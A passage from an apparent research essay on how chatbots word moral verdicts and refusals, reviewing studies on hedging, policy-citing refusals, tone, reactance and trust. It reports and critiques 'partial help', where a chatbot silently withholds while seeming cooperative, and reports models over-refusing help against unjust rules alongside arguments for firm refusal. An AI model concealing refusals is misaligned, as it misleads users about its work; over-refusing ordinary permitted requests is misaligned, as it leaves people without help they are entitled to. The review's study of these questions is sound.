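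The medical experiment needed questions that participants couldn't answer unaided and whose answers the researchers could verify. Medical facts easily meet both requirements, but moral questions rarely do. Using moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees wouldn't solve the problem, because participants would already know the answers. When they don't know, there is usually no agreed answer to mark them against. The best candidates are probably cases where the answer depends on a fact people tend to overlook, and where most people would agree once someone pointed it out.

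Researchers can still measure how much a wording influences people without deciding who is right, by assigning opposite verdicts at random, as the trolley experiments did. If two groups told "it's wrong" and "it's fine" ended up 30 points apart, and two groups told "I think it's wrong" and "I think it's fine" ended up 20 apart, the hedge would have removed a third of the influence. Someone who shares Hills's view would probably welcome the reduction if people used the freedom to weigh the reasons. On Sliwa's view, whether the reduction was good would depend on whether the users were better judges than the adviser.

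In the medical experiment, people without an AI got more answers right than people with the unhedged one, so anything that made them rely on their own resources was likely to help. They also had nothing to gain from either answer. The laptop seller, however, would gain $100 by deciding that the lie is acceptable, and may hear "I think it's wrong" as permission to disagree. A hedge can encourage users to think for themselves, but it can also make it easier to rationalise the answer they want. No one has tested which happens more often with a chatbot's moral advice, and it probably depends on how much the user wants a different answer.

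Participants drew on their own internet searches for 34% of responses when an answer carried a first-person hedge, compared with 23% when it didn't. No website will settle what the seller owes the uncle, but the seller can ask someone else or go back over the reasons, which is closer to autonomy than looking up an answer. Scientific American's *The Upside of Uncertainty* describes research in which a little uncertainty made people think harder about a message, which helps when the arguments are strong and can backfire when they are weak. If the same holds for chatbots, "I think it's wrong" should work best with a good reason attached.

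Users may also interpret moral doubt differently from factual doubt. More than half of the people who saw hedges in the medical experiment thought the system had failed to find, reconcile or understand the information it needed. A few suspected that it was avoiding liability. "I'm not sure it's wrong" could mean that the assistant lacks a fact about the uncle, that it can't weigh the promise against the money, or that reasonable people disagree. It could also mean that a company would prefer its product not to take sides. These differences may matter. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that the effects of expressing uncertainty varied with its type, and it treated a lack of consensus as a separate type. Much moral doubt comes from a lack of consensus, but most participants in the medical experiment attributed the doubt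 to missing or conflicting information.

The meaning of "I think" could also depend on the listener's view of morality. Someone who regards every moral claim as an opinion already takes "it's wrong" to mean roughly "I think it's wrong", while someone who hears "it's wrong" as a statement of fact would take "I think" as a sign of doubt. Most people seem to treat some moral questions as factual but not others, so the same hedge might weaken a verdict on robbing a bank and make no difference to one on abortion. An experiment that averaged over many topics could miss this effect.

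The medical results apply most readily to the parts of moral advice that a user can check. For example, the seller can verify the claim "He's still counting on it" by phoning the uncle. An assistant could say, "It's wrong to tell him the laptop has died, though I'm not sure he still needs it." This wording limits "I'm not sure" to whether the uncle needs the laptop, and states the judgment about lying as firmly as the assistant has grounds to.

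## Refusals that cite a rule, state an opinion or change the subject

An assistant cites policy only when it refuses a request, so evidence about the effects of citing policy has to come from studies of chatbot refusals. These studies mostly asked people how frustrating or appropriate a refusal seemed. None measured whether the refusal changed people's beliefs about right and wrong.

### Four styles of refusal

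*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal: baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. It reports two studies, one on refusals due to a chatbot's technical limits and one on refusals due to policy restrictions. The table gives a made-up reply to the laptop seller in each style.

| Style | A possible reply to the laptop seller | Nearest of the three wordings |
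|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "I can't help with that." | None |
| Factual | "I can't write that, because my guidelines exclude messages meant to deceive someone." | Appeal to policy |
| Diverting | "I can't write that, but I could help you ask your uncle for a higher price." | None |
| Opinionated | "I don't think people should lie to their family over money, so I'd rather not write that." | First-person framing |

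A factual refusal is equivalent to citing a policy only when the fact it states is a rule. A chatbot that says it can't open a link is also stating a fact, but users are unlikely to take that as a comment on their morals. The study of policy restrictions is therefore the more relevant of the two. The opinionated style is closer to "I think it's wrong", but an opinion needn't be a moral judgment. For example, a chatbot could say it finds a topic too personal for a machine to discuss without implying that the user was wrong to raise it.

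The baseline refusals, which were brief and gave no reason, did worst. People found them significantly more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. People generally liked refusals that changed the subject. Users apparently want a refusal to include more than a "no", but these findings don't show whether they prefer a rule or an opinion.

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) addresses that question a little more directly. It uses data from Chatbot Arena, where people enter a prompt, read replies from two models and choose the better one. In nearly 50,000 of these comparisons, ordinary replies won 36% of the time, refusals on technical grounds 16% and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. Against an ordinary reply, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%.

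Any refusal will look worse than a reply that does the job, so the gap between technical and ethical refusals is more interesting. Wording may not explain all of that gap, because people get technical refusals when they ask for things like live data and may half expect them. Pasch's ethical category also includes every refusal that stems from content moderation, so it covers both "my guidelines don't allow that" and "that's wrong". Pasch suggests that people dislike ethical refusals because they seem to judge the user's intentions, whereas technical ones only state a limit. If so, users should rate a refusal that cites policy somewhere between the two, since it states a limit that somebody chose.

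The penalty was smaller for detailed refusals that stayed close to the user's prompt and for refusals of clearly sensitive prompts, such as those involving something illegal.

### Explaining, redirecting and quietly holding back

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment. Each of 480 people in the US asked four simulated chatbots two questions each, for a total of 3,840 rated replies. The questions looked innocent, such as a request for classic jokes or an explanation of how vaccines work, and each came with a motive for the participant to adopt. The person asking about vaccines might be a medical student with an assignment, or someone writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines don't work. The replies, which GPT-4o had written in advance, either helped in full or held back in one of four ways.

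Zheng and colleagues adapted three of Wester and colleagues' refusal styles: a bare refusal, a refusal with an explanation, and a redirection to a safer topic. They left out the opinionated refusal, which is the style closest to "I think it's wrong", and added partial help, which gives general information but nothing the user could act on. The averages below are calculated from their published regression results. All the scales run from 1 to 7, and higher scores are better except for frustration.

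| Reply | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial help | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Bare refusal | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Compared with full help, a bare refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points, while partial help raised it by 1.11, about 60% less. Ethical appropriateness also fell about three-quarters less with partial help than with a bare refusal.

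Adding an explanation to a bare refusal raised transparency by about 1.5 points but lowered frustration by only about 0.5. That makes sense, because someone who understands a refusal still hasn't got what they asked for. Giving reasons can make a refusal seem more open and more proper, but it may not keep users happy.

The explanations don't seem to have cited a policy. In the example that Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4o, the chatbot declined because the information "could potentially enable harmful activities". Li and colleagues would count that as an ethical reason, the kind they found in most refusals. The experiment is good evidence that people prefer some reason to none, but it doesn't show how they would react to "my guidelines don't allow that".

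Redirection did worse here than I would expect given the popularity of Wester and colleagues' diverting style, perhaps because the alternatives weren't much use. The sample redirection offered "general resources" on a related topic, whereas an offer to help the laptop seller ask for a higher price would address the seller's problem, the missing $100.

Changing the subject can also imply a judgment. Li and colleagues separately categorise replies that suggest an alternative and present it as morally better than what the user asked for. An example is telling a seller "I could help you tell him the truth instead", which most sellers would recognise as criticism. Some replies that were meant kindly implied a harsher judgment. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional in case the user was having thoughts of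 harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such concern treats the request as a sign of illness or bad character, and could provoke the user as much as open condemnation would.

### The trouble with partial help

Zheng and colleagues tested partial help, which they defined as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and that never mentions holding anything back. This differs from doing the harmless part of a task and saying what was left out. The assistant might tell the laptop seller that messages like the one requested usually open warmly, explain that circumstances have changed and thank the other person for understanding. The seller could then write the lie alone, without learning that the assistant objected.

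Partial help that hides the refusal does little for the seller's autonomy, since it gives the seller no reason to weigh. It is also hard to reconcile with honesty, and would seem to violate Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude should say so when it refuses. Yet participants rated partial help about as transparent as an explained refusal, and if anything slightly more so. They presumably didn't realise that the chatbot was withholding something, so a high transparency rating can mean that users missed the concealment.

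Zheng and colleagues recommend partial help to respect users while keeping them safe. They found that nine language models seldom offered it and that reward models (the programs that score replies during training) often ranked it lowest, which they regard as a mismatch between training and what users want. But users who prefer a reply they don't recognise as a refusal haven't agreed to be refused without being told. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment and then tell participants what the chatbot had done. If their ratings for partial help then fell below those for an explained refusal, the case for partial help would be much weaker.

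### Why approval doesn't show that a refusal was wrong

Participants who had adopted a harmful motive also preferred full help. They rated it about 1.7 points more ethically appropriate than a bare refusal, 1.0 more than an explained refusal and 0.6 more than partial help, according to the summed regression coefficients. The question had asked them to consider how well the reply balanced helpfulness against potential harm, so their ratings were supposed to reflect more than whether they had got what they wanted, but may not have.

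Training an assistant to maximise such ratings would produce one that helps people with bad intentions. This is close to sycophancy, although the assistant would be helping with the user's plan rather than praising it.

The participants' view is easier to understand given that the chatbot saw only an innocent question. Explaining how vaccines work is the right response to nearly everyone who asks, and it would be unreasonable for a chatbot to refuse in case the user was planning a dishonest speech. Participants may have been judging the reply as an answer to the question as written. The laptop seller's request states the deception openly, so people might be more willing to accept a refusal there, but this experiment can't show whether they would be.

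Zheng and colleagues' coefficients imply that participants rated a bare refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate, and about half a point less frustrating, when the user's motive was harmful than when it was innocent. Yet the paper concludes that users with harmful motives react more negatively to refusals. That conclusion seems to rest on the interaction terms alone, which give the difference between the two groups only when added to the other terms that apply. Participants disliked refusals in general, but they took motive into account and disliked unjustified refusals more.

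The motive predicted every rating less well than how closely the reply matched people's expectations of what the chatbot should share. This may be partly circular, since people who like a reply are also likely to say it was what they expected. Still, it suggests that a chatbot could make refusals more acceptable by changing users' expectations before they ask.

### Explanations when refusals are frequent

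Zheng and colleagues' participants each saw every kind of refusal once, but someone who uses an assistant every day may see the same refusal many times. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied repeated refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. In their study, 599 people in the US each read a chatbot's replies to 18 factual questions on subjects such as health and law. The chatbot refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Half of the answers it gave were false.

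Some refusals consisted only of "I am unable to answer that question". Others added that the chatbot couldn't find enough relevant information, or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in 18 replies | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals in 18 replies | 1.24 | 1.41 |

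An explanation clearly helped when refusals were rare, but when they were more frequent the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Even the better score is low. People were more satisfied with false answers than with any kind of refusal, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. This is another sign that satisfaction is a poor guide to how an assistant should behave.

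Repetition, rather than the number of refusals, may have made the explanations less effective. The chatbot had only two explanations, so people who saw four refusals read each one twice, and a reason that seems thoughtful at first can sound like a stock phrase when repeated. An experimenter could test this by comparing four refusals that repeat an explanation with four that each say something specific about the question. Pasch found that refusals do better when they stay close to the prompt, which suggests that the specific ones would remain more effective.

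Explanations seem to have some effect even when refusals are common. After the session, participants who had seen explanations viewed AI refusals in general less negatively, with no detectable difference between those who had seen two explanations and those who had seen four.

The refusals also didn't detectably change how people rated the chatbot overall, on a scale covering warmth, competence, trust and usefulness. Only people who strongly dislike uncertainty rated a chatbot that refused lower than one that never did, by about 0.4 points out of 5. For everyone else, irritation with a refusal doesn't seem to have lowered their opinion of the chatbot. Measures like Pasch's, which compare single replies, may therefore overstate how much refusals reduce trust in an assistant.

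All of these explanations concerned missing or conflicting evidence. An assistant that says "I found conflicting information" admits a limitation and blames no one. An appeal to policy is more likely to sound like a stock phrase, because the rule is the same every time. But repetition might help a rule in a way it can't help an apology for missing information, since a user who gets the same answer to every request for a deceptive message can at least see that the assistant is consistent.

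### Fair procedure and perceived legitimacy

Consistency matters in the psychologist Tom Tyler's account of why people accept decisions that go against them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler surveyed people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts. Their willingness to obey the law depended more on whether they thought the authorities were legitimate than on whether they expected to be caught, and their sense of legitimacy depended heavily on fair procedure. People care whether an authority lets them state their case, applies its rules neutrally, treats them with respect and seems to be trying to do the right thing. They can accept an unwelcome decision reached in this way, and can resent even a welcome one that wasn't.

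Refusing with "My guidelines don't allow that" sounds neutral because it implies that anyone would get the same answer, and it doesn't accuse the seller of anything. But it suggests that nothing the seller says will change the answer. "It's wrong to tell your uncle that" shows some concern for doing right, and the seller can argue with it, but it could seem disrespectful, particularly to someone who asked only for a message. "I think it's wrong" may invite discussion more openly, but it could make the refusal look like one program's personal preference, which is a weak reason to turn anyone down.

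Research on Reddit is closer to the chatbot case. Volunteer moderators there remove posts that break a forum's rules, and sometimes explain why. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 users shortly after a removal. Those who had received an explanation, or had read the forum's rules, were more likely to consider the removal fair. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, a companion study of 32 million posts, found that users who got explanations were less likely to have another post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for designers of automated refusals.

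Neither study assigned explanations at random, so moderators may have explained themselves more often to users who were already inclined to cooperate. Reddit also differs from a chatbot in ways that probably make citing a rule work better there. A forum's members write its rules, which are public, and a post affects everyone who reads the forum, whereas a request to an assistant is private and the rules were written by a company the user has never dealt with directly.

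Someone who wants to keep posting in a forum also has a reason to learn its rules, but the laptop seller may learn only how to get round one, by asking for a message that says the laptop "is no longer available". Li and colleagues suggest that the reason a model gives could affect whether users change their plans, distrust the model or just rephrase the request. A company that counted fewer refusals after it began citing rules couldn't tell from that number which of these had happened.

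It may also matter when users learn of a rule. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in mental health conversations in *Beyond the Single Turn*, using a survey of 53 people and interviews with 16. Both users and mental health professionals wanted chatbots to say early on what they can and can't do, because people form expectations long before a refusal disappoints them. Survey participants also rated the effects of refusals in real cases on a 7-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with averages of 3.49 for the short term and 4.07 for the long term. The sample is small, the long-term ratings are predictions, and many cases came from online complaints. Still, if people come to accept some refusals later, experiments that ask for a rating within seconds will miss that change.

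Citing a rule should therefore help most when the user can look it up, can see that it covers the request and has reason to think that others get the same treatment. The refusal "I don't write messages meant to deceive someone, whoever is asking" meets all three conditions fairly well. It may work particularly well for a seller who thinks the lie is harmless, because the seller can accept the rule without agreeing that the lie does harm.

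The same kind of reply looks evasive when the assistant mentions "guidelines" without saying which, when a slightly reworded request gets through, or when the request is so harmless that the rule seems to protect the company more than anyone else. If the seller asks whether the lie would be wrong, "my guidelines don't allow that" doesn't answer the question. An assistant might have good reasons for not answering, but it would do better to give them.

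This is mostly inference from courts and forums. An experiment could test it by varying only the assistant's explanation for refusing the laptop message, then asking participants whether the company is entitled to have such a rule and whether the assistant is entitled to judge the lie. Existing studies don't ask these questions, and ratings of appropriateness and frustration don't separate these judgments from disappointment at not getting the message.

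### Rules that don't deserve respect

People can regard a rule as legitimate when it isn't. Fair procedure may make this more likely, since a polite and consistent explanation can lead people to accept a bad rule. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) raise the related objection that language models refuse to help people break rules regardless of whether the rules deserve to be followed.

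To test this, they had Gemini 3 Pro Preview write 1,290 requests in which a user describes a rule and asks for help getting around it. The rules come from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, landlords, employers, schools and families. In about five-sixths of the cases, something undermines the rule. The authority may have no right to impose it, its content may be unjust or absurd, someone may be applying it unfairly, or the user may have a good reason for an exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates by family status. In the remaining cases the rule is fair, and a good assistant should decline. Automated checks removed cases where a politically moderate person wouldn't immediately see the injustice, and two human reviewers each approved 98% of a sample of 200.

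Pattison and colleagues collected replies from 18 model configurations, including versions of Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. They used GPT-5.4 to classify the replies with the model names hidden, and its classifications of whether a reply had helped closely matched those of human reviewers.

| | Helped with undeserving rules | Helped with fair rules |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 24.6% | 4.2% |
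| Grok 4 | 58.0% | 33.5% |

The models failed to help with 75.4% of requests to get round rules that didn't deserve compliance. Some of these requests called for dangerous knowledge, such as how to defeat a security system, but the models also declined 59.6% of those that didn't. In 56.5% of the refusals, the model considered the reason for doubting the rule and declined anyway. The true share is probably lower, because the classifier found such reasoning more often than human reviewers did.

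The headline figure makes the models look less helpful than they were. It counts a reply as a refusal unless it contains advice the user could follow to break the rule, even if the reply offers sympathy, general information or directions to a legal remedy. A tenant whose landlord has imposed a discriminatory rule against children might be better off complaining to the housing authority than hiding a child. Pattison and colleagues deliberately excluded requests for help with legal remedies because they wanted to study evasion, but a model that suggests a complaint is still helping the user.

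The rules in these cases belong to other people, whereas an appeal to policy cites the assistant's own. An assistant can combine the two by saying "My guidelines don't allow me to help people break their tenancy rules". This turns the landlord's rule into the assistant's and gives the tenant no opening to say that the landlord's rule is unjust. The tenant could at least have argued with "it's wrong to break your tenancy agreement". Pattison and colleagues didn't count how often models used either wording, so their results are more about what models do than how they phrase it.

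Real laws may have a similar influence. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested leading models for its report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* It found that models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board doesn't assume that developers intended this. But a user who got such an answer would have little way of knowing that a censorship law might have influenced it, and even less if the assistant cited unnamed guidelines.

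### The case for predictable rules

A defender of firm rules can cite Pattison and colleagues' figures. Grok 4 helped people get round far more of the undeserving rules than the average model did, but it also helped them get round a third of the fair ones. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that it was more permissive but no better at telling fair rules from undeserving ones. Their dataset also contains many more undeserving rules than fair ones, and the reverse may well be true in everyday life. If only one in five requests concerned an undeserving rule, a model with Grok 4's rates would help people get round more than two fair rules for every undeserving one.

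The dataset was also designed so that users' accounts are reliable. In real conversations, an assistant hears one side and usually can't check it, and nearly everyone who wants to get round a rule can describe it as unfair. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a quarrel from a different point of view changed about a quarter of models' verdicts. An assistant that judged every rule on its merits might therefore favour people who tell their story well. A fixed rule treats the honest tenant and the skilful liar the same way. It also lets people know in advance what the assistant will do, and critics can object to the rule itself instead of to millions of separate decisions that nobody else can see.

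This is a strong argument against leaving everything to the model's judgment, but it doesn't justify the refusals that Pattison and colleagues observed. A rule can contain exceptions and still be predictable, and models already show some ability to apply exceptions. Where no dangerous knowledge was involved, they helped with about 40% of requests involving undeserving rules and, by implication, about 7% of those involving fair ones. A developer could publish a rule that allows help when the stakes are low and little harm would follow if the user's story were false. Hiding a cat from a landlord might qualify, but getting round a safety inspection wouldn't.

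Defenders of refusal tend to overlook that a rule that seems cautious in each conversation could leave people with fewer places to learn how to cope with unjust rules. People have long learned this from one another, often in public forums. Pattison and colleagues worry that if users turn to assistants instead, and the assistants decline to help, those forums will stop growing and the knowledge will become harder to find.

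Predictability is also a reason to tell users which rule applies. A user told only "I can't help with that" can't predict the next refusal or object to the rule behind it, even though the policy may be consistent. An assistant could tell the tenant, "I don't help people hide things from their landlords, because I can't check the facts. From what you describe, though, your landlord's rule looks discriminatory, and you can challenge it." This reply gives the assistant's rule, the reason for it and a moral opinion about the landlord's conduct, and keeps the three separate.

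## Forceful, warm and analytical wording

An assistant can use any of the three wordings in a stern, friendly or detached tone. For example, "It's wrong to tell your uncle that" might follow a kind remark about money being tight, or come with an exclamation mark and an order to drop the idea. Studies of tone in health campaigns, robots and chatbots mostly measure how people felt about the message or the speaker, and less often whether their views changed.

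### How reactance works

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966, and *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) reviews the research on it. The theory defines a freedom as a person's belief that they may act, feel or think in a certain way. When a message threatens a freedom by making it harder to exercise, the person feels reactance, an urge to get the freedom back. The urge is stronger the more the freedom matters to them. The most direct way to restore the freedom is to do what the message warned against, in which case the message backfires. People can also think less of the speaker, deny that there is a problem, or do something similar to what the message warned against.

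The laptop seller might write the lie without help, decide that a chatbot shouldn't judge families, or look for a different excuse. But the theory covers only freedoms that people believe they have, so it doesn't predict these reactions in a seller who never felt free to lie to a relative.

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly. For years, researchers often assumed it was the cause when a message failed, which made the theory hard to test. In 2005, Dillard and Shen found a way to measure it, using two experiments with messages that urged people to floss or urged students to drink less. They varied how strongly the messages threatened readers' freedom. Readers rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated they felt, and wrote down what they had been thinking. Dillard and Shen compared four accounts of reactance: anger alone, counterarguing alone, the two working separately,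 and the two as parts of a single reaction. The last account fitted best in both experiments. This mixture of anger and critical thoughts also accounted statistically for the whole effect of the threat on readers' attitudes and intentions.

People can get annoyed with a message for reasons unrelated to freedom, such as an ugly font, so researchers also ask whether readers felt that "the message tried to make a decision for me". In an experiment with 955 people, *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) found that the data best fitted a model in which people first perceive a threat to their freedom and then react to it.

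### How much forceful language costs

Miller and colleagues (2007) tested how college students responded to controlling language and whether a closing note could help. Reynolds-Tylus lists the study among those in which controlling language worked badly and reactance was associated with a lower opinion of the source. At the end of a message about physical activity, some students read, "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." Others read a neutral note about the next part of the study. Students told they were free to decide felt less threatened.

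In later studies, such a note helped with a forceful message about recycling but not with a mild one, and a much shorter version had no effect in radio advertisements about organ donation.

An assistant could add "it's your decision" to an objection, but the phrase is ambiguous on a moral question. The laptop seller is free to lie only in the sense that nobody will prevent it, whereas students are free to skip exercise in nearly every sense. The seller might therefore take "it's your decision" to mean that the lie is acceptable after all. The assistant would avoid this by offering a choice between honest options, such as "You could ask him for more money, or tell him you've changed your mind." Reynolds-Tylus describes a study of skin cancer messages in which readers felt less threatened when the message recommended two behaviours instead of one.

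Forceful language can backfire. In a 2010 dissertation, Bessarabova found that a high-threat message moved attitudes and intentions away from what it recommended. But the typical adverse effect seems to be small. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, which combines 33 studies from 2005 to 2024, puts the correlation between threatening language and reactance at 0.20, or about 0.4 standard deviations. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 health studies with 10,658 participants. Petrova (2026) reports in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* that Ma, Ma and colleagues found reactance consistently but weakly reduced persuasion.

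Multiplying the two links gives a rough estimate of the total effect. Even if the second link were as strong as the first, the correlation between forceful wording and reduced persuasion through reactance would be only 0.04, which a developer would struggle to detect. But the results varied widely between studies, so some audiences may react much more strongly. Petrova also reports the researchers' concern that people who often receive bossy messages could come to resist health advice in general. The same could happen to someone whose assistant objects to something every day.

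These studies mostly concern campaign messages, not chatbot replies. *The impact of behavioral topic on psychological reactance arousal* (2022) comes closer. In that study, 765 people read messages about student drinking or sexually transmitted disease. The researchers attributed the messages to a US health agency, a person with the health problem or an AI, and varied how threatening the language was. They mainly found that the topic affected both how much reactance people felt and how they tried to restore their freedom, so a tone that works for advice about a laptop may not work for advice about an affair.

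### A rebuke in proportion to the request

The closest test of a forceful "it's wrong" is a robotics study, *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019), which examined whether a robot that declines an unethical command should match its tone to the seriousness of the command. Fifty-eight people in the US watched videos of a robot called Pepper teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money.

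Pepper answered with a question or a rebuke. In the wallet case, it either asked "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?" or said "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Each participant saw all four combinations and rated the harshness of each reply on a scale from "not enough" to "too much", with the ideal in the middle.

| Request | Pepper's reply | Harshness | Change in how much people liked Pepper |
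|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Question | About right | No clear change |
| Hint | Rebuke | Much too harsh | Clear drop |
| Look in the wallet | Question | Perhaps not harsh enough | No clear change |
| Look in the wallet | Rebuke | Probably about right | No clear change |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that a refusal should be as forceful as the request is serious. Their data left almost no doubt that the rebuke was too harsh a reply to the request for a hint. The evidence that the question was too soft a reply to the request involving the wallet was much weaker, favouring that view by less than three to one.

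The liking ratings support matching even less. If people liked a robot best when its tone fitted the request, they should have rated the rebuke lower than the question after the hint and higher after the wallet. A statistical model that allowed for this pattern fitted slightly less well than one in which the type of reply and the type of request had separate effects. People may simply have liked the gentler reply more. Jackson and colleagues recommend that designers choose the milder reply when unsure, and their data support this better than exact matching.

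In later work from the same group, *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) ask which kinds of politeness a robot should use when it refuses, on the premise that people expect its response to be proportional. In *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues have since reassessed their earlier case for "bounded proportionality", the idea that a robot should scale its response to the offence but keep it within limits.

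The 2019 experiment also measured something close to moral belief. Participants rated how serious each request was and how permissible it would be for Pepper to comply. Jackson and colleagues had expected the rebuke to make compliance seem less permissible, but the ratings depended on the request and not detectably on the reply. Compared with the hint, the rebuke made participants like Pepper somewhat less and had no detectable extra influence on their moral judgments. Both replies expressed disapproval, though, and no group saw Pepper say nothing, so the study couldn't show whether disapproval itself had an effect.

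Participants also watched someone else get rebuked. A person who hears "It's wrong!" about their own request may resent it more than an onlooker does, because their own freedom and pride are at stake. For the laptop seller, the results suggest a firm but calm reply, since lying to an uncle for $100 is worse than asking for a hint at Battleship and probably not as bad as going through a wallet.

### Warm and analytical chatbots

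Zhang and Zhao (2026) asked a similar question about chatbots in *Not warm or cold, but appropriate*. According to Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, 447 people from a Chinese online panel, mostly young, urban and well educated, first chatted with a bot about stress for about six minutes. Some got a warm bot that expressed care and used emojis, while others got one that was formal, logical and efficient, a style the researchers call competent.

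Participants then read a dilemma that involved either a risk of death or a lesser harm. The bot gave a prewritten recommendation, which either accepted harm to one person for a greater benefit or refused on principle to cause harm. Participants rated how far the bot seemed able to make deliberate moral choices, how much moral feeling it seemed to have, and how trustworthy it was.

Tone alone made little difference to how much moral feeling or capacity for moral choice people saw in the bot, because its effect depended on the dilemma. When the stakes were low, people tended to see more moral feeling in the warm bot and to trust it more. When lives were at stake, they saw more moral feeling and more capacity for moral choice in the competent bot, particularly if it recommended the sacrifice. Zhang told Dolan that people facing a grave decision may want careful reasoning and a sense of accountability.

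The result for severe dilemmas, as Dolan reports it, concerns how people saw the bot's mind. It is less clear that they also trusted the competent bot more. The experiment also had eight combinations of tone, recommendation and severity, with about 56 people in each if the groups were equal, which is a small number for establishing that the effect of one feature depends on two others. Until someone repeats the experiment, the safer conclusion is that making a chatbot warmer doesn't reliably make it seem more moral.

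Zhang and Zhao varied the bot's whole personality, which participants got to know before the dilemma came up. "I think it's wrong" is a much smaller cue, and either bot could have said it. Participants were also rating the bot, so the ratings don't show whether a fitting tone changed anyone's view of the dilemma. The experiments on everyday dilemmas found that advice can sway people who rate the adviser poorly.

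If the pattern holds, warm wording suits the laptop request, because nobody's life depends on it. "I can see why the extra money is tempting, but it's wrong to tell him that" would suit the seller better than a numbered analysis of the promise. Someone deciding whether to end a parent's medical treatment may instead want the considerations set out carefully, and could find emojis insulting.

### Trust follows the verdict

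Changing an assistant's tone can have only a limited effect if users react mainly to what it recommends. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 people in the UK. In the first two, participants gave their own answer to a dilemma and then read a recommendation from a human expert or an AI. In one dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers, and a crying baby will give them away unless someone smothers it.

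The wording was nearly parallel whichever side the adviser took. Both justifications began "An important principle in ethics is" and continued with either the greater good or the claim that "killing people is just wrong". Participants trusted the AI less than the human, even though both gave the same justifications. They were also less willing to trust the AI on other issues and would have blamed someone more for following its advice.

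In all four analyses that accounted for participants' own answers, agreement with the verdict predicted trust more strongly than whether the adviser was human. Participants answered before they saw the advice, so the advice can't have created the agreement. This is good evidence that a low trust rating for "it's wrong" may reflect the user's opinion of the act more than the phrasing.

Even among people who agreed with their adviser to the same degree, those whose adviser endorsed killing one person to save others trusted it less on average. Drawing on earlier research, Myers and Everett suggest that people see such a verdict as a sign of character, and that they wonder whether someone who would sacrifice a stranger would make a good friend. When the choice was just between helping strangers and helping someone closer, such as a lonely mother, no loss of trust remained after the researchers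 accounted for agreement.

In the second study, the remaining penalty for endorsing a killing was larger for human advisers than for AI ones, perhaps because people expect machines to decide by the number of lives saved. Participants were more surprised when an AI rejected the utilitarian option. An AI adviser may therefore face a smaller penalty than a person for raising an unpopular option, although it starts with less trust.

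It is also harder for an AI to build trust. The more people agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree again on a different problem, but agreement with an AI didn't raise their expectations in the same way. A seller who thinks the assistant is right about the uncle may be no more confident in its next moral remark.

Two further studies looked at consistency. In the larger one, 377 people compared four advisers on whether an employee should kill a random colleague to stop a bomb. They put the least trust in the adviser who changed the answer when the employee was a woman instead of a man, and the most in the one who always said no. Another adviser switched to yes when the number of people saved rose from five to about 1,000. Participants agreed with this adviser more than with the one who always said yes, but did not trust them detectably more. Consistency seems to have made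 up for some of the disagreement.

That is a problem for chatbots, because many of their verdicts changed when Van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the same quarrel. A user who noticed such a change would probably lose more trust than a warmer or firmer tone could restore.

### Is "that is wrong" controlling?

According to Reynolds-Tylus, researchers commonly define freedom-threatening language by how explicit it is. By that definition, "it's wrong" looks risky because it leaves little room for interpretation. But explicit messages often contain commands too, and in those cases nobody can tell whether the explicitness or the commands annoyed people.

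*An explication of the reactance processing model* reports an experiment in which 550 college students read messages about sunscreen that varied independently in how explicit, how vivid and how threatening to the reader's choice they were. Threats to choice and vivid language provoked reactance, but explicit language did not. This is the best evidence that an assistant can state a verdict plainly without seeming to give an order. For example, "It's wrong to tell your uncle that" is explicit but contains no command, while "You mustn't tell your uncle that" does contain one, and "You have to see that it's wrong" also tells the user what to think.

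Ma and colleagues looked for signs of threatening language, including words such as "must", exclamation marks, statements that the reader has no choice, and "absolute allegations". A calm "it's wrong" avoids the first three. It's debatable whether it counts as an absolute allegation, because it admits no exceptions but doesn't insist that disagreement is impossible. Pepper's rebuke combined "you shouldn't", "it's wrong" and an exclamation mark, so we can't tell how much of its harshness came from the moral claim.

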